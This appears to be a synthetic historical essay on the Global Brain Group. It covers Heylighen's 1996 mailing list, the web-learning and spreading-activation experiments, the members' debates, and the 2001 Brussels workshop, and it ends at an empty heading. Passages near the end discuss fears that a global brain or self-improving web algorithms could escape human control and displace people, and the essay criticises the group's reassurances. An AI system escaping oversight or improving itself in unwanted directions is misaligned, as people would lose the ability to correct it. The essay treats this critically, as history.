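# The Global Brain Group and its mailing list, from 1996

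## How the group was founded and who joined it, 1996 to 1997

The Global Brain Group was a small circle of researchers and authors who thought that people and computers, joined by the Internet, were turning into one intelligent system, which they called the global brain. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian physicist who had moved into systems theory at the Free University of Brussels, brought the group together in August 1996 and managed its email discussion list, GBRAIN-L. He defined the global brain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000) as the emerging intelligent network formed by all the people on the planet, their computers and the links between them. On this definition, nobody is in charge of the network, and its thinking is spread across all of its parts.

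The group belongs to the early history of thinking about machine intelligence because its members expected that intelligence to arrive by an unusual route. Heylighen wrote in the FAQ that artificial intelligence aims at a system that is intelligent on its own, while global brain research tries to strengthen the intelligence people already have, individually and together. He called this intelligence amplification. He also argued that a network could start from everything already in documents and people's heads, whereas getting knowledge into AI programs had always been the bottleneck. Yet he saw a likeness to the Singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's term for a break in history that would come once a machine could create a more intelligent machine. Heylighen's counterpart was a network clever enough to improve its own thinking. Not every member thought people would be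 part of the new mind from the beginning. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence and How it Will Transform*, an essay of about 1996, Ben Goertzel expected a Web mind that would at first be separate from people and would only later draw them in.

### The Principia Cybernetica Project

The group was an offshoot of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a complete philosophy out of evolutionary theory and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project* begins with Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist who had to leave the Soviet Union for the United States in 1977 because of his political activity. Turchin wanted many authors to write a philosophical system together. In 1987 he came into contact with Cliff Joslyn, a software engineer and systems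 theorist, who suggested using hypertext and electronic mail. The two wrote a deliberately provocative "Cybernetic Manifesto", and in the autumn of 1989 Joslyn began posting the project's documents to a mailing list for cyberneticians, where they started a heated argument. Heylighen replied with detailed comments and became the project's third editor in spring 1990.

In July 1993 the project put its material on a web server, the first in Belgium. By 1998 the site was getting about 8,000 requests a day. A Belgian research grant paid for a full-time assistant, Johan Bollen, who started in January 1994 and later joined the group.

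The name Principia Cybernetica alludes to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead applied mathematical methods to the foundations of mathematics. The editors meant to do the same for cybernetics with cybernetic tools, by having people work together over a network to develop a philosophy of people linked by networks. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, was sympathetic but saw limited results. He thought the website was popular and rich, but it had not revived cybernetic philosophy, and its ideas were basically the ones it had started with. His main exception was the global brain, an idea he thought people understood much better than they had ten years before. He gave the group's list some of the credit, though he wrote to it himself.

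Two of the project's ideas matter for everything that follows, and the same piece of biology explains both. A single living cell can survive on its own. When cells multiply and stay together, they can become an animal, an organism of a new kind with thousands or millions of cells in it. Turchin called such a step a metasystem transition: separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. At first the new control may be crude, and do little more than hold the cells together. In the project's notation, as Principia Cybernetica Web sets it out, A is the activity at the top level of control before the transition, and A′ is the new activity that appears above it, so that

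control of A = A′.

The formula describes what the new level does but not how it is built. An observer can therefore identify a transition without knowing the exact structure of the systems involved, which makes the idea easy to extend from cells to societies. But an observer can also easily announce a transition without identifying what does the controlling. In defining the global brain, Heylighen held both that nobody controls the network and that its appearance is a prime example of a metasystem transition. These claims are in some tension, and they fit together only if the controller is the network as a whole.

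The idea of a superorganism takes the same step again. If cells can combine into an organism, organisms might combine into a larger one, with individual people in place of the cells. In *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen compared factories to the digestive system, roads and railways to the arteries, and the communication network to the nerves. But people compete and quarrel, and they are far more independent than the cells of a body, so he thought society was more like a slime mould, whose cells can live alone or together. He also left open whether humanity would merge into one "super-being" or the network would merely enlarge the powers of individuals and produce a multitude of "meta-beings".

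### The first nine members

In April 1996, before the group existed, the project held a symposium in Vienna on ways of picturing computer networks, and some of the group's future members were on the programme. In the call for papers, *Theories and Metaphors of Cyberspace*, Heylighen (1995) mentioned Vinge's singularity and suggested that society's collective intelligence might rise to a new evolutionary level. He also asked contributors to move beyond metaphors to testable models. Heylighen and Bollen were scheduled to speak on the Web as a "super-brain", and the physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress on global brains and communication.

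The group itself followed four months later, in August 1996. The announcement is in the project's newsletter for July and August, collected in Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest 1996-98*. It describes a "study group" to discuss how a global brain might emerge from the computer network and act as a nervous system for the human superorganism. Only people who had done active research on the subject and published books or papers about it could take part. The nine members were Peter Russell, Gottfried Mayer-Kress, Gregory Stock, Lee Chen, Johan Bollen, Ben Goertzel, Joël de Rosnay, Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen.

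The sources differ on who founded the group. Heylighen named himself and Goertzel as founders in the FAQ and in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Organizations Associated with Principia Cybernetica*, a 1999 page. But Principia Cybernetica Web's biographical sketch *F. Heylighen* names him as the only founder, as does Goertzel's profile *Francis Heylighen*. The earliest account also suggests that Heylighen founded it alone. In his essay of about 1996, Goertzel wrote that Heylighen had assembled the list, and that he himself had qualified for it "only narrowly", by having posted a rough draft of an article on his own website.

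Heylighen found the group's members by searching the world's literature for anything on the global brain. The group's page and bibliography both date from 4 October 1996, according to the site's log, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Changes-Additions 1996-97*. The bibliography, *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, starts with Herbert Spencer and H. G. Wells, and all nine members were among the living authors it listed. The members' writings varied widely, though they agreed that something like a global brain was on its way. They had different ideas of what it still lacked.

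Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, thought that human society lacked consciousness. He had published *The Global Brain* in the early 1980s (the sources give both 1982 and 1983) and seems to have coined the term. He started from James Grier Miller's living systems theory, which catalogued the functions that anything alive has to perform. He later told the list that human society already showed 18 of the 19 characteristics of a living organism and lacked only reproduction, since humanity had not yet colonised another planet. Russell thought that humanity's awakening, however, depended on the inner state of individual people. He expected meditation and similar practices to bring it closer. Once there was enough awareness in humanity as a whole, he thought, humanity would settle into a new, self-steering form of organisation. Computers played only a minor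 part in this. Goertzel found the book in a shop in the early 1980s, enjoyed it and regarded it as good science fiction.

Mayer-Kress applied Russell's vision to the Internet. In a 1995 paper with Cathleen Barczys, "The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network", he drew on the science of complex systems, in which a collection of parts can change abruptly to a new level of organisation if the parts are numerous enough and communicate fast and intensely enough. They argued that the brain has some 10 billion neurons, that the Earth was approaching 10 billion people, and that the Internet and teleconferencing were supplying the communication. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a later review of the idea's history, Heylighen called this numerical argument a coarse analogy that leaves out how and why a new level of organisation should appear. The numbers are also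 doubtful. Goertzel, making a different point in his own essay, put the brain at between 100 billion and 10 trillion neurons, which would leave humanity short by at least a factor of ten.

The paper's more modest ideas hold up better. Mayer-Kress and Barczys wanted to use the network to model complicated problems, and they saw one of the dangers early. In a passage in organism.earth's *Gottfried Mayer-Kress*, they call for procedures to protect users against "planted fake news and data".

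The biologists in the group cared less about awakening. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) describes a superorganism of humans and machines that is already well advanced. Stock compares the growth of railways and communication networks with the growth of arteries and nerves in a body. He gives many statistics on economic, social and technical progress, and is optimistic about nearly all of them. In this view, people do not need to change their outlook, because ordinary technological progress is already producing the superorganism.

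Joël de Rosnay, a molecular biologist and prolific writer of popular science, called his cybernetic superorganism the cybiont. He had long studied society as a system through which matter, energy and information flow, and in *L'homme symbiotique* (1995) he added chaos theory, self-organisation and the new multimedia networks. His central idea was that people would live in symbiosis with the technology around them, and that a higher intelligence might emerge from it. De Rosnay was more interested than Stock in what governments should do about it. The FAQ names him and Mayer-Kress as perhaps the first people to connect the global brain with the Internet.

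Turchin is harder to classify. His *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) describes evolution, from single cells to culture, as a series of metasystem transitions, the next of which produces a "super-being". He imagined something like Russell's union of minds, but achieved through hardware. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* describes a union formed by connecting nervous systems directly to machines and to each other. The resulting hybrid would survive more through its organisation than through its flesh, a prospect the project called "cybernetic immortality". Heylighen was more cautious about the timing. In a 1995 paper, he and the psychologist Donald Campbell had concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism and that there were serious obstacles to its becoming one.

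The remaining members wanted to build something. Heylighen and Bollen had algorithms for a web whose links adapt to its readers, and Goertzel had a design for a Web mind made of interacting software agents. Lee Chen, who completed a doctoral thesis on the Internet as a "cyberorganism" in 1997, worked with Brian Gaines on tools to help people collaborate online. They all thought the network lacked certain mechanisms that somebody had to design. Goertzel complained, perhaps a little unfairly to Chen, that only he, Heylighen and Bollen had thought seriously about how to make the Web more intelligent. He found that most of the others assumed commercial software developers would manage that without help from theorists.

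Goertzel called Russell's idea a "global societal mind", in which society itself becomes intelligent, and his own a "global Web mind", in which the computers do. He regarded them as two versions of the same thing and expected the Web mind to lead to the societal mind. The distinction still matters because a network of machines might outgrow people in a way that a society made up of them hardly could.

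### A closed list, and its opening

By early November 1996 the members had begun to write to one another. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Sample Issue of 2-monthly PCP-news* (1996) gave the address of an archive of their discussion, which Bruce Edmonds had set up in Manchester, where he already kept the archive of the project's general mailing list, PRNCYB-L. Outsiders could read the discussion there but could not join it. Superorganisms were also among the main topics that autumn on the general list, which had about a hundred participants.

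The specialists had trouble keeping a conversation going. Goertzel remembered a group of about ten that was "not particularly chatty". By comparison, a new mailing list on memetics, the study of how ideas spread and evolve, drew 500 messages in its first five weeks in 1997. Edmonds and Heylighen were both involved in that list. In its newsletter for May and June of that year, the project said that the founding members were too busy and too few. They decided to admit more subscribers but to select them by written application, because the topic was "bound to attract many mudheads and crackpots".

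The form, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Subscription to the Global Brain mailing list* (1997), went online on 2 June. Applicants gave their affiliations and wrote at least half a page about their interest in the global brain and their ideas on it. Heylighen added successful applicants by hand, and their completed forms then went to the list as introductions. The new rule was much looser than the old one, because newcomers no longer needed a publication. The form asked for references only from people who had some. Members could leave by sending a two-line message to the server.

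By the end of the summer of 1997, about a dozen people of diverse backgrounds had joined, outnumbering the original nine, and the newsletter reported "a lot of additional discussions". Between 2 June and 14 July, the "study group" on the project's website became the Global Brain Group. From then on, the group was separate from the list. Heylighen described the group in the FAQ as mostly a steering committee for the list, working behind the scenes, but he wanted it to become an "authoritative" body that could make itself heard when important decisions about the global brain came up.

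The project's editors (Turchin, Joslyn, Heylighen and by then Bollen) held their annual meeting in Brussels from 20 to 30 June 1997. During the meeting they visited de Rosnay in Paris at the Cité des Sciences, the science museum where he was director of strategy. They talked mainly about the global brain. De Rosnay suggested a conference on the subject and offered to look for research money through institutions where he had good contacts. He also told them that Bill Gates, the chairman of Microsoft and an acquaintance of his, had expressed particular interest in the Principia Cybernetica Project. The newsletter mentions no offer of money from Gates. They agreed that if de Rosnay could not find a publisher for an English translation of his book *L'homme symbiotique*, the project would put it on the Web, as it had done a few months earlier with his older book *The Macroscope*.

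During the same ten days the editors reviewed technologies that might make a website more intelligent, including software agents, groupware and spreading activation, which finds related items by passing a signal along weighted links. They had in mind research proposals that project members and others were preparing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, at the Free University of Brussels and within the group. They concluded that they first needed to understand the state of the art better. The conference did not meet until July 2001, which may have been later than de Rosnay had hoped.

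## What the list discussed: a Web that learns, and the fears it raised, 1996 to 2000

The members started work four years before de Rosnay's conference. Heylighen and Bollen had been experimenting since 1995 with links that adapt to their readers, and people on the list argued about what a more intelligent Web would do to its users. The main record of those arguments is Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ, which Heylighen wrote between August and November 2000. He based it largely on the list's discussions, but warned that participants might not agree with all of his answers and that it was "obviously biased by my own understanding of the issue". Goertzel's essay of about 1996 also includes a few of the earliest messages, which are much blunter than Heylighen's answers.

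### Links that learn from readers

Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, complained that the Web was growing very fast without becoming better organised. Authors linked their pages as they saw fit, often badly, and nothing corrected them. The paper proposed web learning, which applies Hebb's rule to links. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons becomes stronger when they are active in close succession. Similarly, the link between two pages gains weight when a reader visits them in close succession, and links with too little weight disappear from view.

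The system had three rules:

- **Frequency.** A reader who goes from page A to page B adds 1 to the link from A to B.
- **Transitivity.** A reader who goes from A to B and then to C adds 0.5 to the link from A to C, even if that link was not visible before.
- **Symmetry.** A reader who goes from A to B adds 0.3 to the link back from B to A.

Frequency strengthens the links that readers already use, while transitivity and symmetry introduce new ones. Bollen and Heylighen compared this to natural selection acting on variation. They admitted that the values 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary.

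In a hypothetical example, three pages called "dog", "cat" and "mouse" start with every link between them at zero, and each reader goes from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse".

| Link | Rule that applies | Weight after 1 reader | Weight after 10 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog → cat | frequency | 1 | 10 |
| cat → mouse | frequency | 1 | 10 |
| dog → mouse | transitivity | 0.5 | 5 |
| cat → dog | symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |
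| mouse → cat | symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |
| mouse → dog | none | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the "dog" page displays only its ten strongest links, the weakest of which leads to "house" with a weight of 4. After eight readers, the hidden link from "dog" to "mouse" also has a weight of 4. The ninth reader raises it to 4.5, and "mouse" replaces "house" on the list. Readers can then go straight from "dog" to "mouse", and each one who does adds a full point to the link. No rule reduces a link's weight, so a link loses its place only when other links overtake it.

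The experiment used the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts, joined at first by weak random links. Each participant saw one noun and a list of ten others, picked the most closely related word, moved to that word's page and repeated this until they lost interest. Anyone who disliked all ten could ask for ten more. Participants made about ten moves on average. Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, with over 600 volunteers from the Internet each time, and added the symmetry rule only in the second run.

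The network organised itself quickly. At the start, the page for "mind" had links to "table", "order" and "figure". After participants had made 600 choices across the whole network, the page's top three links were "thought", "idea" and "research", and after 4,200 choices "knowledge" had replaced "research". In the second run, the words formed nine recognisable groups, one of which contained "day", "week", "century" and other words for time. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links had gained weight from transitivity or symmetry before readers began choosing them, so the software was suggesting associations that people then accepted.

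Bollen and Heylighen also found a fault, which they called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew more readers, whose visits strengthened those links. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster of words, and the links for words outside it developed very little. The symmetry rule reduced the problem by creating links that led back out. The groups of words in the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the runs started from different random links. Bollen and Heylighen considered this encouraging but not conclusive.

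The experiment is good evidence that simple rules can extract a shared pattern from thousands of small choices, but it is weaker evidence about the Web. The instructions, on Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* (1996), asked participants to choose words with a "clear and intuitive association" and to avoid personal ones. The network therefore recovered the common associations its designers had requested. Readers of real pages want different things, and a promising title can lead to a useless page. Bollen and Heylighen saw this difficulty and suggested adding weight only when a reader stayed on a page long enough or followed a further link from it.

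Extending the rules to the whole Web would also have required a change to HTTP, the protocol by which browsers and servers communicate, because servers would have had to exchange information about which pages a reader had just come from. Heylighen wrote in the FAQ that agreeing on such a standard would be technically, economically and politically difficult. One way to avoid this was a huge central database of links, built from the browsing of millions of people and similar to those that Google and Alexa already kept. He disliked this solution, which was poorly suited to a network without a centre, and expected it to be short-lived.

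### From a memory to a thinking Web

Web learning would give the network a memory. To make it think, Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed spreading activation. The user's query gives some pages a starting value, or activation, according to how relevant they seem. Each page passes its activation along its links, and a page that receives activation from several directions adds it up:

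activation of a page = sum of (activation of each page linking to it × weight of that link).

The process repeats until it produces a good answer or the values become too small. Suppose someone enters "control" and "society", each with an activation of 1. If their links to "government" have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, "government" receives 1.1. A word with a single link of 0.8 from "control" receives only 0.8, so "government" ranks higher, although neither of its links is as strong.

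The numbers here are only an illustration, but the two clues and the answer come from a real test. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen described how he and Bollen made their 150-word network play a French television game in which contestants guess a word from clues. He thought it played about as well as a person, within its tiny vocabulary, but gave no scores. His favourite example of what a larger network might do was a search for information about a dog that keeps licking the mirror. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss a document about animals that like to touch glass. The network could find it by spreading activation from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass".

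On the real Web, small programs called software agents would carry the activation from site to site, copying themselves at each fork. Heylighen and Bollen wanted a cut-off so that the agents would not multiply like viruses.

Online shops such as Amazon were already using part of this idea in collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. In the FAQ, Heylighen called it a simpler and more static version of web learning combined with spreading activation. He thought his own method would detect when a reader had moved on to another subject, while a shop's customer profile would not. He and Bollen later borrowed from the shops. In the extended rules on Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, a link gains more weight if the reader found both pages interesting, and less if many steps or much time separated the two visits.

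Heylighen and Bollen also hoped for a further stage, which they called metarationality. The Web would then create new concepts and rules by itself, and so change its own way of thinking. If most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, the Web might infer that the licking was a symptom, even though nobody had entered that rule. Heylighen and Bollen expected this thinking to differ from human thought in kind, not only in amount.

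In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, Goertzel called Heylighen and Bollen's methods "relatively simple". Their scheme kept pages passive and changed the links between them as readers clicked. Goertzel proposed making the pages active programs that would search for related pages, transform one another and recognise patterns in what the others were doing. Patterns of patterns would build up into a hierarchy, as they do in the visual part of the brain. Each website would also keep a simplified model of the other sites and of how it appeared to them, and he thought that something like a self could grow out of these models.

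Goertzel's practical reason for using the Web was that no single computer of the time came close to the power of a brain, and a purpose-built supercomputer would soon be outdated. If a machine with 100,000 of the best chips took three years to build and chip speeds doubled every eighteen months, it would have only the power of 25,000 of the best chips by the time it was finished. The Web, meanwhile, kept improving as people replaced their computers. But in this argument, people matter more as owners of computers than as minds. Readers' choices were the only source of learning in Heylighen and Bollen's experiment, but one of several in Goertzel's design.

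### "Sane or insane?"

The list's members spent little time on these technical differences. Goertzel had hoped to work out his design there, but found that the discussion kept turning to philosophy. He was struck by how little the members disagreed. Almost everyone expected the Web to become intelligent and to draw people in, and thought this would be good if the result was healthy.

Russell doubted that the global brain would be healthy, and asked the list, "will this growing global brain turn out to be sane or insane?" He compared humanity to a cancer that grows at the expense of its host and finally kills it. Stock, as a biologist, found human selfishness natural, and he thought modern society rather wonderful. Turchin shared Russell's gloom. In his "optimistic scenario", a calamity would force people to change but leave some of them alive. Mayer-Kress replied that a global brain would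 solve the problem, because closer communication would lead countries to see that they gained by cooperating. Brazil, for instance, would find that its economy did better if it kept the rainforest. This argument is optimistic, since countries that understand each other perfectly can still have opposed interests.

Goertzel treated the sanity of a global brain as an engineering problem. He thought it would be sane if its parts understood each other, and that engineers could repair faults while it was running. The one serious obstacle he saw was that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest.

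Outsiders were harsher. In 1996, *Wired* published David Williams's interview with an invented scientist, who declared that the superorganism already existed and was "a big, appallingly stupid fungus". Heylighen listed the piece in the group's bibliography as an intelligent parody, but Turchin was annoyed. He told the list that Williams spoke for the majority, and that the group's ideas "will upset most people". Paulo Garrido raised a serious objection on the Principia Cybernetica Project's general mailing list. If society really was an organism with a brain, he wrote, "most probably we should KILL such a being". He argued that society was a tool for enlarging the freedom of individuals, whereas an organism has to limit the freedom of its parts. Heylighen forwarded the message to the group's list.

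### Conformity, privacy and control

By 2000 Heylighen had answers to most of these fears. The most common was that a superorganism meant totalitarian rule, or a hive like the Borg, the *Star Trek* race whose members share one mind. In the FAQ he replied that a global brain is intelligent only because its members differ. If everyone made the same choices, the group would be no cleverer than one person. He cited the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a system needs a wide range of responses to cope with a wide range of problems. He gave the example of an ant colony whose members never left the existing trails, which would starve once the food along them ran out. In *The superorganism* (2000), on Principia Cybernetica Web, he also argued that Soviet planning failed for lack of feedback, and that a closely connected world would mainly restrain dictators and robber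 barons, because no organisation could easily dominate others it depended on.

Diversity may well make groups smarter, but this does not answer Garrido. The colony benefits from having ants that wander, but an ant that wanders off and finds nothing gets no benefit. A network that needs diversity might also fail to preserve it and become stupid. The political argument also has a gap, because mutual dependence restrains everyone only when it is fairly equal. An organisation on which all the others depend becomes more powerful.

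Another worry was a "tyranny of the majority", in which popular links would drown out unusual ones. Heylighen replied in the FAQ that web learning only adds links and leaves the author's own links in place. He added that each page would adapt to its own visitors, who for a page on quantum gravity would be physicists and not the general public. Members of even the most eccentric minorities could find each other this way. His examples included Trotskyites, "lovers of sweaty feet" and followers of Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members had killed themselves together in 1997.

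The point about separate communities is a good one, but "only adds" is less reassuring than it sounds because readers' attention is limited, as Heylighen himself stressed when he explained why people needed a global brain. In his and Bollen's experiment, only about one participant in four asked to see more than the first ten words. Every link that rises pushes another one down, possibly to where few readers will see it. The Heaven's Gate example also points to a different danger. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Heylighen conceded that people could use the technology to find "kindred spirits" for a hate group, and the mechanism would be the same one that helps the physicists.

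Heylighen answered the privacy worry by saying that the rules need only anonymous totals. The system has to record how many people went from page A to page B, but not who they were, and each user's profile of interests could stay on that user's own computer. Totals are enough for the frequency rule, which only counts. The transitivity rule also needs a record that the same reader went from A to B to C, and a long enough trail of pages can identify a person even without a name. The central database that Heylighen expected as a stopgap would collect such trails. He admitted that the necessary standard for making data anonymous did not exist and that many firms were already recording what their customers did. In the Principia Cybernetica Web bibliography, he called Michael Brooks's June 2000 *New Scientist* feature on the group's work sensationalist for playing down the "in-built protections"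 against a Big Brother. That complaint was a little unfair, because although some protections were part of the algorithms, the most important one, a standard for anonymity, still needed everyone's agreement.

In the FAQ, Heylighen addressed the fear that the global brain could escape human control by comparing it to a market. Nobody controls a market, but it generally supplies what people want, and when it produces slumps or pollution, governments correct it with taxes and rules. An international body such as the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the Web's technical standards, might correct the network in a similar way. The network would also cease to exist if people decided to stop using it.

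The analogy is apt, though perhaps not in the way he intended, because markets respond to people in proportion to their money, and nobody can close one down by disliking it. The consortium publishes standards and cannot tax or punish. Heylighen's other answers also undermine the idea that people could simply stop. He argued that individuals and groups who joined the global brain would gain such an advantage that everyone else would have to follow or be left behind. He also thought that its conclusions would in practice be too complex for any one person to understand fully, and that people would mostly be glad to take its advice. Goertzel had been more direct in his essay, where he expected the global brain to be good in some ways and bad in others, but above all irresistible.

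### Machines that might replace people

The last of these fears was about artificial intelligence itself. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* that intelligent machines might one day displace humanity, and Heylighen included the question in the FAQ. The FAQ answers that such scenarios "seem groundless from the point of view of the GB", because the global brain is meant to add to people's abilities, not replace them. It supports this case for intelligence amplification with the argument that evolution keeps instruments that work as tested building blocks for the next metasystem transition, and that the human brain is the product of many millions of years of testing. It concludes that "something plus brain will be always greater than just something" and promises that "control will always remain in human hands".

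None of this reasoning is enough to support the promise. The group's intention not to replace anyone could not bind other people who were building AI. The argument from building blocks is worse, because it conflicts with the theory behind it. In a metasystem transition, the old top level comes under new control. An animal's cells are well-tested building blocks too, but they don't control the animal. If the global brain is a metasystem transition, the theory predicts that people will survive as parts of it, but gives no reason to expect them to stay in command.

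A few answers later Heylighen was much more careful, and implied that people could lose control. Asked whether the global brain would become conscious, he distinguished a wide sense of the term, the whole community of people and machines, from a narrow one, the algorithms that make the Web intelligent. The algorithms could not yet monitor themselves, but he saw no obstacle in principle to giving them that ability. If people then allowed them to improve themselves, "we will have to make sure" that they did not develop in unwanted directions, which would require people to become more aware of the dangers.

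The two senses of the term partly explain the contradiction. In the wide sense people belong to the global brain, so it can hardly overpower them from outside, and the reassurance is close to true by definition. But Joy was worried about machines, so only the narrow sense is relevant to his fear. In 1996 Heylighen and Bollen had hoped for a global brain in that same narrow sense, a Web that would change its own way of thinking. The answers may also contradict each other because they came from different people. Heylighen thanked Turchin, Joslyn and the futurist Jerome Glenn for material without saying who had supplied what, and the talk of building blocks and transitions sounds like Turchin.

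The FAQ suggests that a regulator might add safeguards to the algorithms, but gives no design for them. Goertzel, who expected the Web mind to begin as a separate being, trusted in its upbringing. He compared the Web of the 1990s to an infant whose first years would shape it permanently, and told the engineers working on it that they were "nursemaids to a new form of life".

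## The first Global Brain Workshop, Brussels, July 2001

The conference that de Rosnay had proposed in Paris met at the Free University of Brussels from 3 to 5 July 2001, with Heylighen as chair. Goertzel, who interviewed Heylighen ten years later for H+ Magazine, said that the idea had partly been his own. According to the workshop's official page, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the organisers admitted at most 30 people, to keep the discussion intense, and scheduled 20 talks of about 40 minutes each. Of the group's first nine members, Heylighen, Bollen, Goertzel, de Rosnay and Mayer-Kress were on the programme, while Russell, Stock, Turchin and Chen were not.

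The organisers called the meeting "GBrain 0" and treated it as preparation for a large conference for a much wider audience, in Silicon Valley in the summer of 2002. They wanted the participants to start planning that conference and to agree on a general definition of the global brain. They also planned a special issue of the journal *Foundations of Science*.

To keep the talks on a common subject, the organizers asked for papers about systems in which people and technology interact. The systems had to do something brain-like, such as learning or solving problems, and this ability had to come from many components rather than one or a few. They also had to have implications for the whole world. These conditions were close to a definition of a global brain, and they excluded any machine that thinks by itself. Goertzel's talk, on an artificial mind as the "cortex" of the global brain, met them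 only loosely.

But Goertzel, writing in H+ Magazine, remembered disagreement. Some participants thought that the global brain already existed in roughly its future form, while others expected a sharp transition to a much stronger form. They also disagreed about whether it would arise by itself from ordinary technical and social activity or whether a group of people would have to engineer it. Heylighen told him that he was "nicely in the middle" on both questions.

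### Was the global brain already there?

De Rosnay expected a sharp transition. In the abstracts the Global Brain Group (2001) put online, he borrowed a thought experiment from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which someone scatters buttons on the floor and ties random pairs of them together with thread. At first, picking up a button lifts only one or two others. When there are about half as many threads as buttons, the small clusters suddenly start to join into a giant one. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and concluded that the Internet must go through a similar change beyond some ratio, perhaps also 0.5. He counted 400 million users, 170 million host computers and about 50 links per site. He thought that 2 billion users and 500 links per site would probably result in "a new form of macrolife" that gradually became conscious of itself.

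His own figures count against him. Fifty links per site is a hundred times the threshold, so if the model applied to the Internet at all, the jump had happened long before 2001. The standard mathematics of random networks makes this more exact. Let r be the number of links per node, and S the share of all nodes that belong to the giant cluster. A node stays outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it, and since each link has two ends, a node has 2r of them on average. This gives

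S = 1 − e^(−2rS).

At r = 0.5 the cluster is only beginning to form. At r = 1 it contains about 80% of the nodes, and at r = 3 more than 99%. At r = 50 it contains practically everything, and ten times as many links would add nothing to it. De Rosnay noted that the cluster grows more slowly once few loose buttons remain, but he did not conclude that the Internet, by his own count, was already past the model's only dramatic change. The model also describes only which nodes can reach which others, and a telephone system passes the same threshold without being able to think.

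De Rosnay had a better idea in the same abstract. People keep the bookmarks, addresses and links they use and drop the others, much as a growing brain keeps the connections it uses. This is at least a way for a network to learn, and it closely resembles Bollen and Heylighen's web learning, but it works gradually and needs no threshold.

In *Simulating a Global Brain*, Anthony Judge, McLaren and colleagues (2001) considered both sides of this dispute. They suggested that the global brain might not have awakened yet, might have awakened only to the level of a reptile, or might already exist and be ill. Judge worked for the Union of International Associations in Brussels, which kept a database of international organisations and the more than 56,000 "world problems" they were concerned with. He suggested that these problems might be the global brain's neuroses. His team had also searched the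 database for vicious circles, in which each problem worsens the next and the last worsens the first. In one of them, man-made disasters damage the environment, which causes shortages and then unrestrained competition for resources, which leads to more man-made disasters. A computer took 500 hours to search 12,397 problems and found 51,555 such loops.

Some of the loops were certainly mistakes in the data, as Judge and his colleagues said, and the work was partly meant to find them. Calling the rest neuroses adds little, because it assumes the brain whose existence was in question. But the work has a practical lesson even without the metaphor, since an organisation that attacks one problem in a loop may see the others bring it back. Directly against one of the workshop's goals, Judge and his colleagues also warned against settling on a definition too early, since one simple enough for everyone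 to accept might miss what mattered.

### A test on the stock market

In *Forecasting Stock Prices Using Collective Intelligence* (2001), Craig Kaplan, who ran a small company in California, wrote that people outside the group often doubted that a network of people could be more intelligent than its members. He thought somebody should show that the phenomenon existed before anyone tried to explain it. He chose to forecast share prices because the result of each decision is known within a day.

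Kaplan recruited ordinary people through the mailing list of Save Our Shores, a local environmental group with about 1,500 members. His company promised the group at least one cent for every forecast. Sixty-three people took part, choosing shares on a website and forecasting each one's price at the close of the next trading day. The software combined the forecasts for each share, giving more weight to people who had been right about that share before. Kaplan then simulated trades, buying a share if the combined forecast was above the day's closing price and selling it if the forecast was below. He traded larger amounts when the predicted change was larger, and settled each trade at the next day's price.

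The test ran for eleven trading days, from 5 to 20 February 2001, and produced 401 collective forecasts from 785 individual ones. Kaplan reported a gain of 0.11%, while the main American share indices all fell. He had beaten the NASDAQ by 12.40 percentage points, the S&P 500 by 5.68 and the Dow Jones by 2.25. Forecasts that combined more people's opinions also did better:

| Individual forecasts combined | Number of collective forecasts | Average gain |
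|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 368 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 17 | 1.73% |
| 4 or more | 16 | 3.23% |

Kaplan took the pattern in the table as a sign of collective intelligence, though he said that a test this small could not settle the matter. The evidence is weaker than he suggested. More than nine-tenths of his "collective" forecasts came from one or two people, too few to call a collective. The good results rest on 33 forecasts, and by his own calculation chance would produce a difference that large almost 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The figures also do not quite match, since the average gain of the three groups, weighted by the number of forecasts, is 0.22%, twice the gain he reported for the whole.

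The comparison with the indices has a worse problem, because Kaplan compared the average result of one-day trades, 0.11%, with what an investor would have lost by holding an index for the whole period. His system could also profit when prices fell, unlike an investor who held an index. That advantage had nothing to do with how many people were thinking, and it was large in a fortnight when the NASDAQ lost about 12%.

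Kaplan continued to work on the idea, and from May 2007 his forecasting service, PredictWallStreet (2013), published daily forecasts before the American markets opened. Better evidence came from a larger crowd. *The 'CAPS' Prediction System and Stock Market Returns*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, describes a study of about 2.5 million predictions that users of an investment website made between November 2006 and December 2008. An investor who bought the shares that users liked and bet against the ones they disliked would have earned over 9% a year, nearly all of it from the bets against disliked shares. So a crowd of amateurs can know something that the market has missed, as Kaplan believed, though this does not settle whether a network that adds up their opinions should be called a brain.

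### Would it arise by itself?

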